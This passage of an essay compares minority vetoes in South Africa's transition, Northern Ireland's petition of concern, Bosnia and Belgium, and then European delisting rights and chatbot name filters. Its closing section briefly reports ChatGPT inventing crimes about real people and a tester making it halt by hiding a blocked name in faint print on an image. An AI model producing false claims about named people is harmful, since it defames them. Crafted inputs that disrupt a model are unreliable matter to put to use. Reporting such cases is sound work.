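Formal talks began in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). The parties soon agreed that an elected assembly would write the final constitution, but they disagreed on what share of the vote should be required to adopt it. The National Party first proposed 80 percent for the most important clauses and then lowered this to 75, while the ANC first proposed 66.7 (The Christian Science Monitor's *In S. Africa*). By mid-May the ANC had moved to 70 percent, and both sides accepted 75 for the bill of rights.

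The remaining gap of a few percentage points makes a large difference to who can block. The table applies each threshold to an assembly of 400 seats, the size the parties later chose. The last column uses the 82 seats that the National Party won in 1994.

| Threshold | Votes to pass | Votes to block | National Party's position with 82 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 267 | 134 | 52 votes short of blocking |
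| 70% | 280 | 121 | 39 short |
| 75% | 300 | 101 | 19 short |
| 80% | 320 | 81 | Could block alone |

In the 1994 election, whose results nobody knew in 1992, the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party won 43 seats. It and the National Party could have blocked a clause together if passing it required a 70 percent majority, but at 66.7 percent they would have been nine votes short.

The government was willing to accept a 70 percent threshold if a senate also had to approve the constitution. The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa Reform Talks Stumble on Constitution* explains that the National Party expected to be overrepresented in that senate, so either arrangement would have let it block clauses it opposed.

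*Status of Discussions in Working Group 2 Prior to CODESA II* (Richards and Phillips, 1992), a memo to CODESA's managers, lists three points besides the percentages on which the negotiators were stuck: a deadline, the role of the senate, and what to do if the assembly could not agree. Under the draft being discussed, an interim constitution with a multiparty cabinet would stay in force until the assembly replaced it. A party with enough votes to block a new constitution could therefore have kept its place in the government by refusing to agree. One proposal, which matches the ANC's reported position on the percentages, would have let a simple majority of the assembly put its text to a referendum after a fixed period. Such a provision matters more than a difference of five percentage points because it changes what the minority gains by waiting.

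### From the deadlock to Slovo's offer

The talks failed on 15 May, and the ANC withdrew its compromise later that month. On 17 June attackers killed more than 40 residents of the Black township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the government of complicity and broke off negotiations. South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock* recounts that de Klerk then dropped his demand for extra senate seats for minority parties, but Mandela insisted that he abandon any form of minority veto. In August several hundred thousand people protested, and most workers joined a general strike.

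Mandela and de Klerk signed the Record of Understanding on 26 September 1992. The South African Government and the ANC agreed that a single elected chamber would write the constitution by a fixed date, with a way to break deadlocks. The chamber would be bound only by principles the parties had agreed in advance. This removed the senate's veto over the text, although de Klerk was still demanding a permanent share in government the next month, according to Southern Africa Report (1992).

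The ANC's offer came from Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party and a former commander in the ANC's armed wing. In late 1992 he proposed that the ANC accept compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years. These "sunset clauses" would also protect civil servants' jobs and allow amnesties. Slovo told The Independent that neither side had won the struggle, so neither could expect the other to surrender at the negotiating table. He would accept a compromise only if it did not permanently block further progress. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, he also thought officials with secure jobs would be less likely to sabotage a new government.

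Some ANC militants called the proposal monstrous. Slovo answered, in an interview reprinted in Green Left's *Winning democracy in South Africa*, that the ANC must "unconditionally reject" permanent power-sharing. The time limit dealt with the main problem with the 1991 plan. The proposal gave some security to white officials who feared the first years of majority rule, but landowners could not expect to hold off reform forever. The ANC's leadership adopted the approach in November.

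### What replaced the permanent veto

The parties approved an interim constitution on 18 November 1993. De Klerk had held out for a minority veto over cabinet decisions but dropped the demand at the end, according to Green Left's *South Africa's interim constitution passed*. Instead, each party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a share of the cabinet, and each party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. This government of national unity was to last until 1999. Under the interim constitution, ministers were to look for consensus, but the majority could decide if they found none.

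The new assembly and senate, with 490 members between them, would write the final constitution together. They needed a two-thirds majority, or 327 votes, and the ANC had 312. If they fell short, a panel of experts would suggest changes. If that failed too, a simple majority could put a text to a referendum, where it needed 60 percent. If voters rejected the text, they would elect a new assembly, which could adopt a constitution with 60 percent of its members. The ANC therefore needed support from other parties at first, but those parties knew they would lose bargaining power if they held out.

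The interim constitution also contained a bill of rights, including a right to property, and 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. A new Constitutional Court would decide whether it complied. One principle required that minority parties have a part in lawmaking "in a manner consistent with democracy". At CODESA, the negotiators had accepted a similar phrase only after agreeing that it neither required nor ruled out a veto.

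The Constitutional Assembly adopted a constitutional text on 8 May 1996 with 421 votes. On 6 September the Constitutional Court refused to certify it. Among other faults, the court found that the Bill of Rights was too easy to amend and that the provinces had substantially less power than before. Parliament had added a procedure in April for handling a refusal (LegalB). The Assembly revised the text, and the court certified it on 4 December.

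This review let judges block a constitution that more than 85 percent of the elected members had approved. The parties had also written the principles before anyone had voted, when the National Party's control of the army and police gave it more influence than its share of the vote would have given it. But the court could only test the text against those published principles, and it had to give reasons, so the National Party could not have used the review to reject a clause merely because white people disliked it.

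The final constitution did not require power-sharing after 1999. De Klerk gave this as a reason for taking his party out of the government in mid-1996, three years early. Ministers without a veto were of little use to the party once it could no longer expect to keep them.

### Whether the settlement did some of the same work

Some of the ANC's allies wondered whether it had conceded too much. Cronin (1994), in *Sell-Out, or the Culminating Moment?*, quoted a student who complained of "a continuous marginalisation of the masses" during the talks.

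The temporary terms for local government came closest to the vetoes of 1991. Wards elected 60 percent of each transitional council, and the formerly white, Coloured and Indian areas were guaranteed at least half the wards, or 30 percent of the council, however few people lived there. Council budgets needed a two-thirds majority. If members from those areas voted together, they needed only a few more seats from the proportional share to block a budget, including one that moved money to Black townships. These councils lasted until the municipal elections of December 2000, so there was a real minority veto over spending during the years when a new government might have changed the most. The veto also protected some Coloured and Indian neighborhoods that were not rich.

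The dispute over property has lasted longer. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution requires the state to pay compensation when it expropriates land, and changing that section takes a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly. Critics argue that compensation makes the victims of dispossession pay for what the old government took from them. The ANC promised in 1994 to transfer 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years, but by 2018 it had transferred less than 10 percent.

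The clause's text favors land reform more than this record suggests. Compensation must be "just and equitable", and market value is only one factor in setting it, along with how the owner acquired the land. It also gives people who lost land to racial laws after 1913 a right to its return or to compensation. In 2017 a panel led by Kgalema Motlanthe, a former president, reported that corruption, weak political will and poor training had held back land reform more than the need to pay owners. For many years land reform also received less than 1 percent of the national budget, a share the ANC could have raised by a simple majority. The 1991 plan would have let the National Party also block such an increase.

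In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend section 25, the constitution's property clause, to allow expropriation without compensation in some cases. The amendment needed 267 votes but got 204, with 145 against. Parties that defended existing owners voted against it, but so did the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical party that wanted the state to take custody of all land. If that party's 44 members had supported the amendment and every ANC member had turned up, it would have passed. Parliament instead passed an Expropriation Act by an ordinary majority, and President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in January 2025. The act relies on the unamended property clause and allows the state to pay nothing for some land, such as abandoned land.

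## Northern Ireland's petition of concern and same-sex marriage, 1998 to 2026

Northern Ireland's parties agreed in 1998 to share power under a settlement that contained several minority vetoes, two years after South Africa adopted a constitution without one. The settlement, known as the Belfast Agreement or Good Friday Agreement, largely ended a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people in three decades. The mostly Protestant unionists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and the mostly Catholic nationalists want a united Ireland. Nationalists remembered fifty years of unionist government, while unionists could see that they might not always be the larger group. Each side wanted a guarantee that the other could not use the new Assembly against it, and the petition of concern was part of that guarantee.

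### Thirty signatures and two tests

Members of the Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or "other". Most decisions need a simple majority, but a few, such as the budget, always need support from both communities. The petition lets members demand the same for other decisions:

1. At least 30 members sign a petition about a matter that is due for a vote.
2. The matter then has to pass one of two tests. Under parallel consent, it needs a majority of everyone voting, a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting. Under a weighted majority, it needs 60 percent of everyone voting, including at least 40 percent of the unionists and 40 percent of the nationalists.
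3. If it fails both tests, it falls, even if most of the Assembly voted for it.

The negotiators of 1998 had planned a more careful process. Deb (2021), in *Judicialising the legislative process*, explains that the Agreement provided the petition for "key decisions" and expected a special committee to check a petitioned measure against equality requirements unless the Assembly voted otherwise. But the law that put the Agreement into effect let members petition on anything the Assembly votes on. According to CAJ (2018), a human rights group in Belfast, no petition had ever led to a referral to the committee, so petitioned measures were decided by a vote count without any inquiry into whether they would harm anyone.

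### How one party came to hold the veto

A petition of concern needed signatures from 30 of the Northern Ireland Assembly's original 108 members, or 28 percent. No party won that many seats in 1998, so a petition needed support from more than one. According to the Assembly's figures, members presented only seven petitions before October 2002, when the British government suspended the Assembly for more than four years.

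The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which had opposed the Agreement, won 36 seats in 2007 and 38 in 2011. The 2011 election produced 56 unionists, 43 nationalists and 9 others. In a full chamber, a weighted majority required 23 unionist votes, and only 18 unionists sat outside the DUP, so the party could lodge a petition and defeat the measure on its own. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had enough members to defeat a measure after a petition was lodged, but with 29 seats it needed one more signature to lodge one itself.

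Unionists were also a majority of the Assembly in those years. The petition was meant as a safeguard against majorities, but it had become most useful to the DUP, the largest party in the larger community, which could use it whenever other unionists wouldn't vote with it. The political scientist Jon Tonge told a parliamentary committee that members lodged 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016, 86 of them from unionist parties. In Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting)* (2021), he describes many of the DUP's petitions as a "solo run".

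The DUP lost this power at the March 2017 election. The Assembly shrank to 90 seats while the threshold stayed at 30, and the party won 28.

### What the petitions were about

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* sorts some of the 159 petitions from 1998 to 2017 by subject and apparent motive:

| Communal concern | Petitions | Other motives | Petitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 13 | Welfare reform | 19 |
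| Local government reform | 10 | Planning reform | 7 |
| Irish language | 9 | Same-sex marriage | 5 |
| Flags | 4 | Travelers' rights | 4 |
| Bill of Rights | 2 | Abortion | 2 |

These examples cover fewer than half of the petitions, so they can't show which kind was more common. Sorting by subject also has limits, because a petition can concern a community's identity without protecting anyone vulnerable. Language and flags are plainly communal matters in Northern Ireland, but a unionist veto on support for Irish would protect the larger community's preferences against those of a smaller one.

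In the fight over welfare, both sides used petitions in ways far removed from their original purpose. In 2015 the Assembly debated a bill to bring in benefit cuts like those in Britain. Most of the petitions on it came from the DUP, which opposed 47 amendments, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. Sinn Féin and its allies then used a petition to block the bill. Steven Agnew, the Green leader, says in The Detail's *Petition of concern* that parties were using the device to protect their own interests. He also says he signed four petitions when he was the only Green member, and that this let him influence welfare reform.

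Benefit claimants live in both communities, so neither side was defending its own community specifically. The petition against the whole bill is easier to sympathize with because it protected poor people, but it did so through a rule that counted them only as unionists or nationalists. Deb mentions that parties also petitioned to save ministers from censure, which is harder to excuse.

Raw counts of petitions exaggerate the number of disputes. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Petitions of Concern* finds that the total for 2007 to March 2013 falls to 32 if petitions on the same bill count as one. The Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, a total that compared well with the Scottish Parliament's, so the petition had not stopped ordinary lawmaking. The paper notes that nobody can know how many proposals members dropped because they expected a petition. It also doesn't cover the years with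 the most petitions, which came later.

### Five votes on marriage

England, Wales and Scotland allowed same-sex couples to marry from 2014, and voters in the Republic of Ireland approved it in a referendum in May 2015. In Northern Ireland the Assembly voted on the question five times, and the DUP lodged a petition each time:

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 45 | 50 |
| April 2013 | 42 | 53 |
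| April 2014 | 43 | 51 |
| April 2015 | 47 | 49 |
| November 2015 | 53 | 52 |

Only the last of the five petitions changed a result. The first four motions would have failed without one. The fifth had a majority of one, with a few unionists in favor, but failed because it had far less than 40 percent of the unionist vote.

Even that petition blocked only a motion asking the Executive, Northern Ireland's power-sharing cabinet, to bring in a bill. The DUP had a veto in the Executive too, because since 2007 any three ministers have been able to demand a cross-community vote there. According to CAJ (2021), ministers used this power in the 2016 to 2017 term to block even a public consultation on same-sex marriage. A member could have introduced a bill without the Executive, but the DUP still had enough seats to petition against it.

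The UK Parliament could change the law without the Assembly's agreement because it had kept the power to legislate for Northern Ireland. After the vote of November 2015, New Statesman (2015) wrote that if Parliament did nothing, it would abandon gay people in Northern Ireland to the DUP's veto, but if it stepped in, it would undermine the principle that Northern Irish politicians decide Northern Irish matters.

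The second objection became much weaker in January 2017, when the Executive collapsed over a mismanaged energy scheme. The Assembly then passed no laws for three years. In July 2019 the UK government needed a bill to extend the deadline for forming a new Executive, and the Labour member Conor McGinn proposed adding same-sex marriage to it. The House of Commons agreed by 383 votes to 73. The resulting act required the government to legalize same-sex marriage unless the parties restored the Executive by 21 October. They missed the deadline, the law changed on 13 January 2020, and the first couple married that February.

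Just over four years passed between the blocked motion and the new law. The petition caused only part of that delay, because a bill would have taken time to write and, after January 2017, there was no working Assembly to pass one.

### Whose interest the veto protected

The DUP grew out of the evangelical Protestantism of its founder, the minister Ian Paisley, who led a campaign in the 1970s to keep sex between men illegal. By the time of the marriage votes, its members were arguing more narrowly that marriage was the union of a man and a woman, that civil partnerships already gave same-sex couples similar legal rights, and that courts might force churches to perform weddings against their beliefs.

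Churches had a real interest at stake, but the Assembly could have protected it by copying Parliament's existing law for England and Wales, which let religious bodies refuse to marry same-sex couples. The DUP's view of marriage was sincere and many people shared it, but a sincere moral objection does not show that a community is under threat, and allowing same-sex couples to marry would not have affected anyone's right to be British.

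The Catholic Church opposed same-sex marriage as firmly as the main Protestant churches did, so opposition was not limited to unionists either. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* makes the same point about abortion. Arlene Foster, then the DUP's leader, said in 2018 that nationalists were emailing to say they would vote for her party because of its stance on abortion.

The rule protected the two large communities from each other, but it did not protect gay people, who were a small minority in both. Neither gay unionists nor gay nationalists could marry. They held far fewer than the 30 seats needed to lodge a petition, so they depended on other members to speak for them, and unionist votes decided the matter for nationalists too.

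A defender of the DUP could answer that communities should decide what is vital to them. Haymond (2020) explains in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* that a fixed list of protected subjects is harder to abuse, but may leave out something that later matters a great deal to a minority. If communities decide what is vital, the DUP had a case in November 2015, because nearly all the unionists in the Assembly voted against the motion.

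That reply would justify a veto on anything most unionists disliked, so no use of the petition could count as misuse if enough members of one community voted together. Two polls in 2015 also found 64 and 68 percent public support for same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland, so the Assembly's unionists may have been less representative on this than on the union with Britain. The marriage petition of November 2015 was a captured use of the veto, because a party that led the government used a safeguard meant for communities to keep a moral rule in force against a group weaker than itself.

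### The reforms of 2020

The parties restored power-sharing in January 2020 under a deal called *New Decade, New Approach*. They promised to use the petition only as a last resort and to return it to its "intended purpose". They also agreed to three changes in procedure:

- The 30 signatures must come from at least two parties.
- A petition must come with a statement of its grounds. (*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* would go further and require reasons that others could accept.)
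- A 14-day period of consideration follows, in which members can look at any report on whether the measure meets equality and human rights standards. The petition takes effect only if 30 members confirm it afterwards.

Parliament wrote the first and third changes into law in 2022. Members lodged no petitions in the two years after the deal. But the reforms did not change ministers' veto in the Executive, and CAJ records that DUP ministers used it three times in 2020, twice against the health minister's plans for Covid restrictions.

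The DUP's need for allies stopped one petition in March 2022, when the party wanted to block a bill promoting schools that teach Protestant and Catholic children together. The smaller Ulster Unionist Party voted against the bill but refused to sign the petition. The bill passed by 49 votes to 38, according to ITV News' *How MLAs voted on Stormont integrated education bill* (2022).

The two-party rule had little to do with this, since the DUP no longer had 30 members. The rule is also easy to satisfy. Traditional Unionist Voice, a third unionist party, has one seat, so a DUP with 29 members would need only that member's signature to lodge a petition.

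### Petitions since the Assembly returned

The DUP brought down the Executive again in February 2022, this time over post-Brexit trade rules, and the Assembly did not return to normal work until February 2024. Unionists have since lodged at least two successful petitions.

The first, on 8 December 2025, concerned a motion asking for Northern Ireland's politicians to have observer status in the European Parliament. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2025) lists 31 signatories from three unionist parties. Nobody withdrew during the 14 days, and one more member signed. On 12 January 2026 the motion won 50 votes to 33. That was 60.2 percent, enough to meet the overall threshold for a weighted majority, but the motion fell because no unionists voted for it, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026). Later that day the Assembly passed by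 simple majority a separate motion for an EU office in Belfast, which the blocked motion had also called for.

This petition had a better claim to protect a community than the one on marriage. Closer ties to the EU bear on whether Northern Ireland belongs with Britain or with the Republic, and unionists can no longer rely on a majority in the Assembly. But the motion's only effect would have been a letter. SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026), a party statement, complains that the reforms should have kept petitions away from motions with "no legal or procedural effect". The Assembly had not yet written this limit into its standing orders, which are its rules of procedure.

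The second petition, in June 2026, blocked an attempt to raise the age at which the police can arrest and charge a child. The age is 10, and three parties proposed 14, or 12 for the most serious offenses such as murder. *Move to raise NI minimum criminal age to 14 blocked* reports that the DUP and Traditional Unionist Voice reached the threshold only when four Ulster Unionists signed. In the vote, 32 nationalists supported the change and 34 unionists opposed it. Slugger O'Toole's *What you need to know* (2026) adds that 16 members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, also voted in favor, but their votes could not make up for the lack of unionist support.

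Jon Burrows, the Ulster Unionist leader, called the proposal flawed, said it belonged in a separate bill, and said the UN's advice to raise the age "does not cut it with victims". These are ordinary arguments about criminal justice, and they may be good ones, but they don't show how the change would hurt unionists as a community. The children who face prosecution come from both communities and cannot vote. A coalition of children's groups called the petition a misuse of a protection for minority rights, according to NI4Kids' *Stormont Petition of Concern Delays Vote on Raising Age of Criminal Responsibility*. Paul Givan of the DUP denied that unionists had abused it. On the published arguments, the coalition is right, and this looks like another captured use.

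The period of consideration worked as intended in one respect, because the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *NIHRC Submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly on the List of Amendments* (2026) gave members official advice before the vote. But members could ignore the advice, and it led no unionist to vote for the change.

The rules still do not include the promised statement of grounds. In November 2026 the Assembly's Committee on Procedures proposed four new standing orders, described in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*. An optional paragraph would allow, but not require, a statement with a petition. Standing orders need cross-community approval, so either community can block limits on its own veto, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can.

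### Bosnia and Belgium

Bosnia and Herzegovina's "entity vote" has done much more damage. The 1995 peace settlement divided the country into two largely self-governing entities, one mainly Serb and the other mainly Bosniak and Croat. The Serb entity elects 14 of the 42 members of the national House of Representatives, and ten of those 14 can block any decision there. Deadlock in the central government helps parties that want it to do less, and *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* reports that Serb parties have used the entity vote many times to weaken the central state and strengthen their own region.

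Belgium's language groups have hardly ever used their alarm bell. Haymond notes that a group using it must explain which interest is at risk, whereas a petition of concern needed only signatures. The alarm bell also only delays a bill, and a group that refuses to settle will probably bring down its own government.

The fear of losing office can't be the whole explanation, because it has not restrained Northern Ireland's parties in the same way. Slugger O'Toole quotes an estimate that the Executive has been out of action for about 40 percent of the time since 1999. Belgium's groups also had not recently fought a war, and they could settle many of their disputes in separate regional governments. Haymond recommends vetoes that cover a limited range of subjects and lead to compulsory mediation. Belgium's record fits the advice about mediation, although its alarm bell might have seen little use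 even under a worse design.

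## Delisting and erasure requests used by the powerful, 2014 to 2026

Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines for delisting, which removes a link to a page, such as a newspaper article, from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the page is true and lawfully published. The request works as a veto over what other people find, although the search company can refuse it. One person can make the request alone, whereas a petition of concern in Northern Ireland takes 30 signatures. Most people who use this right are private individuals, but politicians and convicted fraudsters have used it too.

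### An auction notice from 1998

In 1998 the Barcelona newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices of an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who had social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. He asked the newspaper to remove the information, and it refused, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. Spain's data protection authority sided with the newspaper, which had published the notices on a ministry's orders, but told Google to remove the links. Google challenged the decision in court.

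Costeja won his case, *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos*, in the Court of Justice of the European Union on 13 May 2014. The court held that a search engine must, on request, remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the person's rights override "as a rule" the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page. The main exception is for people with a role in public life.

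Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, established a broader right to erasure. A person can make an organization erase their data if, for example, it no longer needs the data, is using it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after the person objects. The article makes exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, archives, research and legal claims. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for violating the right.

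### The search company as first judge

A delisting request to Google goes through four steps:

1. The person fills in an online form, provides proof of identity, lists the pages and explains how they relate to him or her.
2. A Google employee considers whether the request is valid, who is making it, what the page is about and who published it.
3. Google removes the link or refuses. If it removes the link, the page stays online, and people can still find it by searching for something other than the name.
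4. If Google refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

Publishers and the public have no part in delisting decisions. Google used to tell websites which of their pages it had delisted, but it stopped in early 2024 after a Swedish court found that these notices breached the requester's privacy. Websites now learn only that someone has made a request, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). Requesters can appeal if Google wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone can notice when it wrongly delists a page. Google also risks a fine for refusing too many requests, with no similar legal risk for granting too many.

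### Who asks and who succeeds

The most detailed figures come from Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*. Between May 2014 and May 2019, about 503,000 requesters asked Google to delist 3.23 million pages, and it delisted 44.5 percent of them. From January 2016 its reviewers also recorded who was asking:

| Requester | Share of pages requested | Share of those pages delisted |
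|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minors | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figures outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Officials and politicians | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Companies | 2.2% | 0% |
| People acting for someone who had died | 0.4% | 24.3% |

More recent totals are similar. By 16 February 2025, Google had received 1.73 million requests covering 6.81 million pages and had delisted 51.3 percent of the pages it had finished reviewing, according to its *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*. Private individuals had made about 91 percent of the requests since 2016, and officials and politicians just under 2 percent.

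Google supplied all of these numbers. Its employees wrote the study, its reviewers assigned the categories, and outsiders can't check the decisions because the requests are confidential. Google had fought the right in court and then had to apply it, so it had reasons to make the right look burdensome and its own decisions look sensible.

If the figures are roughly accurate, they are good evidence against the claim that delisting mainly serves the powerful. Three-quarters of requesters asked to have five pages or fewer delisted. The website with the most delisted pages is mrkoll.se, a Swedish people-search directory. Google delisted 97 percent of the pages that showed personal details such as a home address, but only 3.4 percent of those about the requester's political activities and 19.5 percent of those about wrongdoing at work.

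The figures can't show how many requesters were rich, though. "Private individual" is the default label, so it covers both a nurse and a wealthy investor whom the public has never heard of. Even with low success rates, Google delisted roughly 8,700 pages for officials and politicians in less than three and a half years, and about 22,500 pages on professional wrongdoing. Many of those decisions may have been right, since the wrongdoing category includes acquittals, but nobody outside Google can tell.

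Frequent requesters did better than everyone else. The 1,000 most frequent, 0.2 percent of all requesters, submitted 16.3 percent of the pages and obtained 23.4 percent of the delistings. Google must therefore have delisted about 64 percent of the pages they submitted and about 41 percent of the rest. Most of these 1,000 requesters were law firms and reputation managers. Google rejected about a quarter of the pages for errors such as incomplete addresses, and these requesters may have made fewer errors, or they may have chosen pages that were easier to get delisted. But if professional help improves the odds, people who can pay for it benefit more from the right, even when reviewers treat every request alike.

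### People with something to hide

Some of the delistings that Bertram and colleagues describe are easy to defend because the public lost very little. Google delisted an interview with a minor who had survived a terrorist attack, and nude pictures of someone who had left the adult webcam business for another career.

A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google fake documents showing that a court had acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 pages from the results for his name. He later asked it to delist reports of another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. Google's reviewers then rechecked the papers he had sent, found that they were fake and restored all the links. If he hadn't made the second request, the pages might still be delisted.

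Politicians usually have a harder time getting pages delisted. Google refused to delist a Wikipedia page about a prominent former politician's conviction, although he said the conviction was spent, meaning the law no longer required him to disclose it. It also refused a Bulgarian politician's request to delist 11 pages, most of them about allegedly illegal professional conduct.

Courts can examine delisting claims more closely than a reviewer can. In 2018 the High Court in London heard separate cases from two businessmen with spent convictions, known as NT1 and NT2. NT1, who had conspired to falsify accounts, lost his case. He showed no remorse and was still in business, so the judge thought that people who dealt with him might need the information. NT2 had conspired to intercept communications, but he won because he had pleaded guilty and expressed remorse, and the judge saw little risk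 that he would reoffend. Both men had been successful in business, so the result depended on what the public still had reason to know, which is a better test than the requester's wealth.

The EU's court ruled in 2022 that a search engine must delist a page if the requester provides evidence that a significant part of it is plainly inaccurate. The case arose after two people connected with investment companies complained about critical articles. The search company doesn't have to investigate, and it can keep the link if the evidence is unclear. This makes it harder to remove an article just by calling it false, but a search company may still struggle to recognize forged evidence.

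### Changing a newspaper's archive

Belgian courts went further than delisting, which leaves the original page unchanged, and ordered the newspaper Le Soir to alter an article. The 1994 article reported a car accident in which a drunk driver, a doctor whom the courts call G., killed two people and injured three. G. received a suspended sentence in 2000 and was legally rehabilitated in 2006. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online, and the article began to appear in searches for his name. In 2010 he asked the paper to remove the article or make it anonymous because he feared losing his job or his patients, but the paper refused. A court ordered it in 2013 to replace his name with an X in the online version, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2014.

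The newspaper's publisher, Patrick Hurbain, argued that this violated his freedom of expression. He lost by 12 votes to 5 in July 2023, as Tomlinson (2023), in *Case Law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium*, reports. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) set out seven factors for courts to weigh:

- the nature of the information
- how much time has passed
- whether the information is still of interest
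- how well known the person is, and how he or she has behaved since
- the harm from keeping it online
- how easy the archive is to reach
- the effect on press freedom

G. was unknown to the public, and the article was only about twenty lines long. The court agreed with the Belgian judges that the article should not become a "virtual criminal record".

ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement from a free speech organization, calls such changes "akin to rewriting history". In G.'s case the loss to history seems small, because readers can still learn everything about the accident except his name. Publishers worry more about the precedent. The court accepted that newspapers might start leaving names out of articles, or articles out of their archives, to avoid such requests. It tried to limit this by requiring proof of serious harm and allowing changes only where strictly necessary.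 Claims to be forgotten can also fail. In 2017 the same court ruled against an international businessman who wanted to suppress a New York Times article linking him to organized crime. Le Soir also got a full hearing, which publishers don't get when they lose a link on Google. But a small website that can't afford years in court may give in to a weak claim.

### Reputation firms and false notices

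Some people pay firms to get around the public-interest test. Eliminalia, a Barcelona company, promised to "erase your past". In 2023 the French nonprofit Forbidden Stories and its partners published an investigation based on nearly 50,000 leaked company documents. One report from the investigation, OCCRP's *Eliminalia* (2023), found more than 1,400 clients, including hundreds accused or convicted of crimes such as drug trafficking, sexual assault and fraud. Others were ordinary people trying to remove malicious posts.

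Rueckert (2023), in *The Gravediggers*, tells how the firm pursued a Mexican journalist, Daniel Sánchez. He had reported on a surveillance company with a state government contract. Its parent group paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to remove 13 articles, including his. Sánchez then got an email from a supposed EU "Compliance Department", which said his article broke the GDPR. On the advice of a press freedom group, he left the article up. A month later, a complaint to the US company that hosted his news site accused him of stealing the article. As proof it linked to a copy on another website, with an earlier date and a different author. The host threatened to take the whole site offline, so he removed the article. To challenge the complaint he would have had to appear in a court in Arizona, which he couldn't afford. (The man named as the author and complainant says that someone used his name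 without his consent.)

In the Mexican case, the false GDPR claim failed and the false copyright claim worked, although OCCRP says the firm manipulated "right to be forgotten" laws. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, hosts act quickly on complaints because they can otherwise become liable, and they don't have to weigh the public interest. The case is therefore stronger evidence against removing material without weighing the public interest than against the European right to be forgotten.

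The European right is open to abuse as well. OCCRP reports that Google briefly delisted an article by the Italian outlet IrpiMedia about a company that cleans up reputations, and told the outlet that the text violated the GDPR. The European Federation of Journalists' *Open letter to the European Commission* (2023) warned of increasing abuse of EU privacy law. Eliminalia had changed its name by then, but La Marea's *El ‘método Eliminalia’ para borrar información sigue vigente* (2024) found that its staff were still demanding removals under false identities, sometimes in the name of law firms that didn't exist. Answering such a demand properly takes much more work than the very little needed to send it.

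### Names that stopped a chatbot

A search engine can remove a single link, but the language models behind chatbots don't keep a separate record on each person. Training turns text into billions of numbers, and developers have no reliable way to find one person's data among them and delete it. They can either remove the data from the training text and retrain the model, which is very expensive, or filter the chatbot's output.

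Chatbots also give false information about people. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had told him that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about him. In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with true details about his family and home town. Such rights should protect people like Holmen, and nobody else loses anything if OpenAI stops ChatGPT from repeating the false story.

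Blocking a whole name is a much cruder remedy. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and fixed the problem within days. But several other names also stopped the chatbot. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. A third was Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, who had reportedly made a request under the GDPR.

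Hood and Turley had good reason to complain, but the block covered true information as well as false, and it affected everyone who shared their names. A resident of Hood's district couldn't have used ChatGPT to look into his record as mayor. OpenAI didn't publish a list of blocked names or its reasons for choosing them, so users couldn't tell whether a name was blocked because of a legal request, a threatened lawsuit or a mistake. The known names are too few to prove that prominent people got special treatment, although most belonged to people with a public position. Strangers could also misuse the blocks. Riley Goodside, who tests how such systems respond to unusual inputs, showed that a blocked name in faint print on an image could make ChatGPT break off its answer.

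Regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to an AI model itself. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and let it return after OpenAI agreed to changes, including a way for people to object to the use of their data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can assert their rights only over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it, and that authorities could order a company to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. Under Hamburg's view, filtering a chatbot's output may be enough to meet an erasure request, while the board's opinion leaves room for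 claims against the model.

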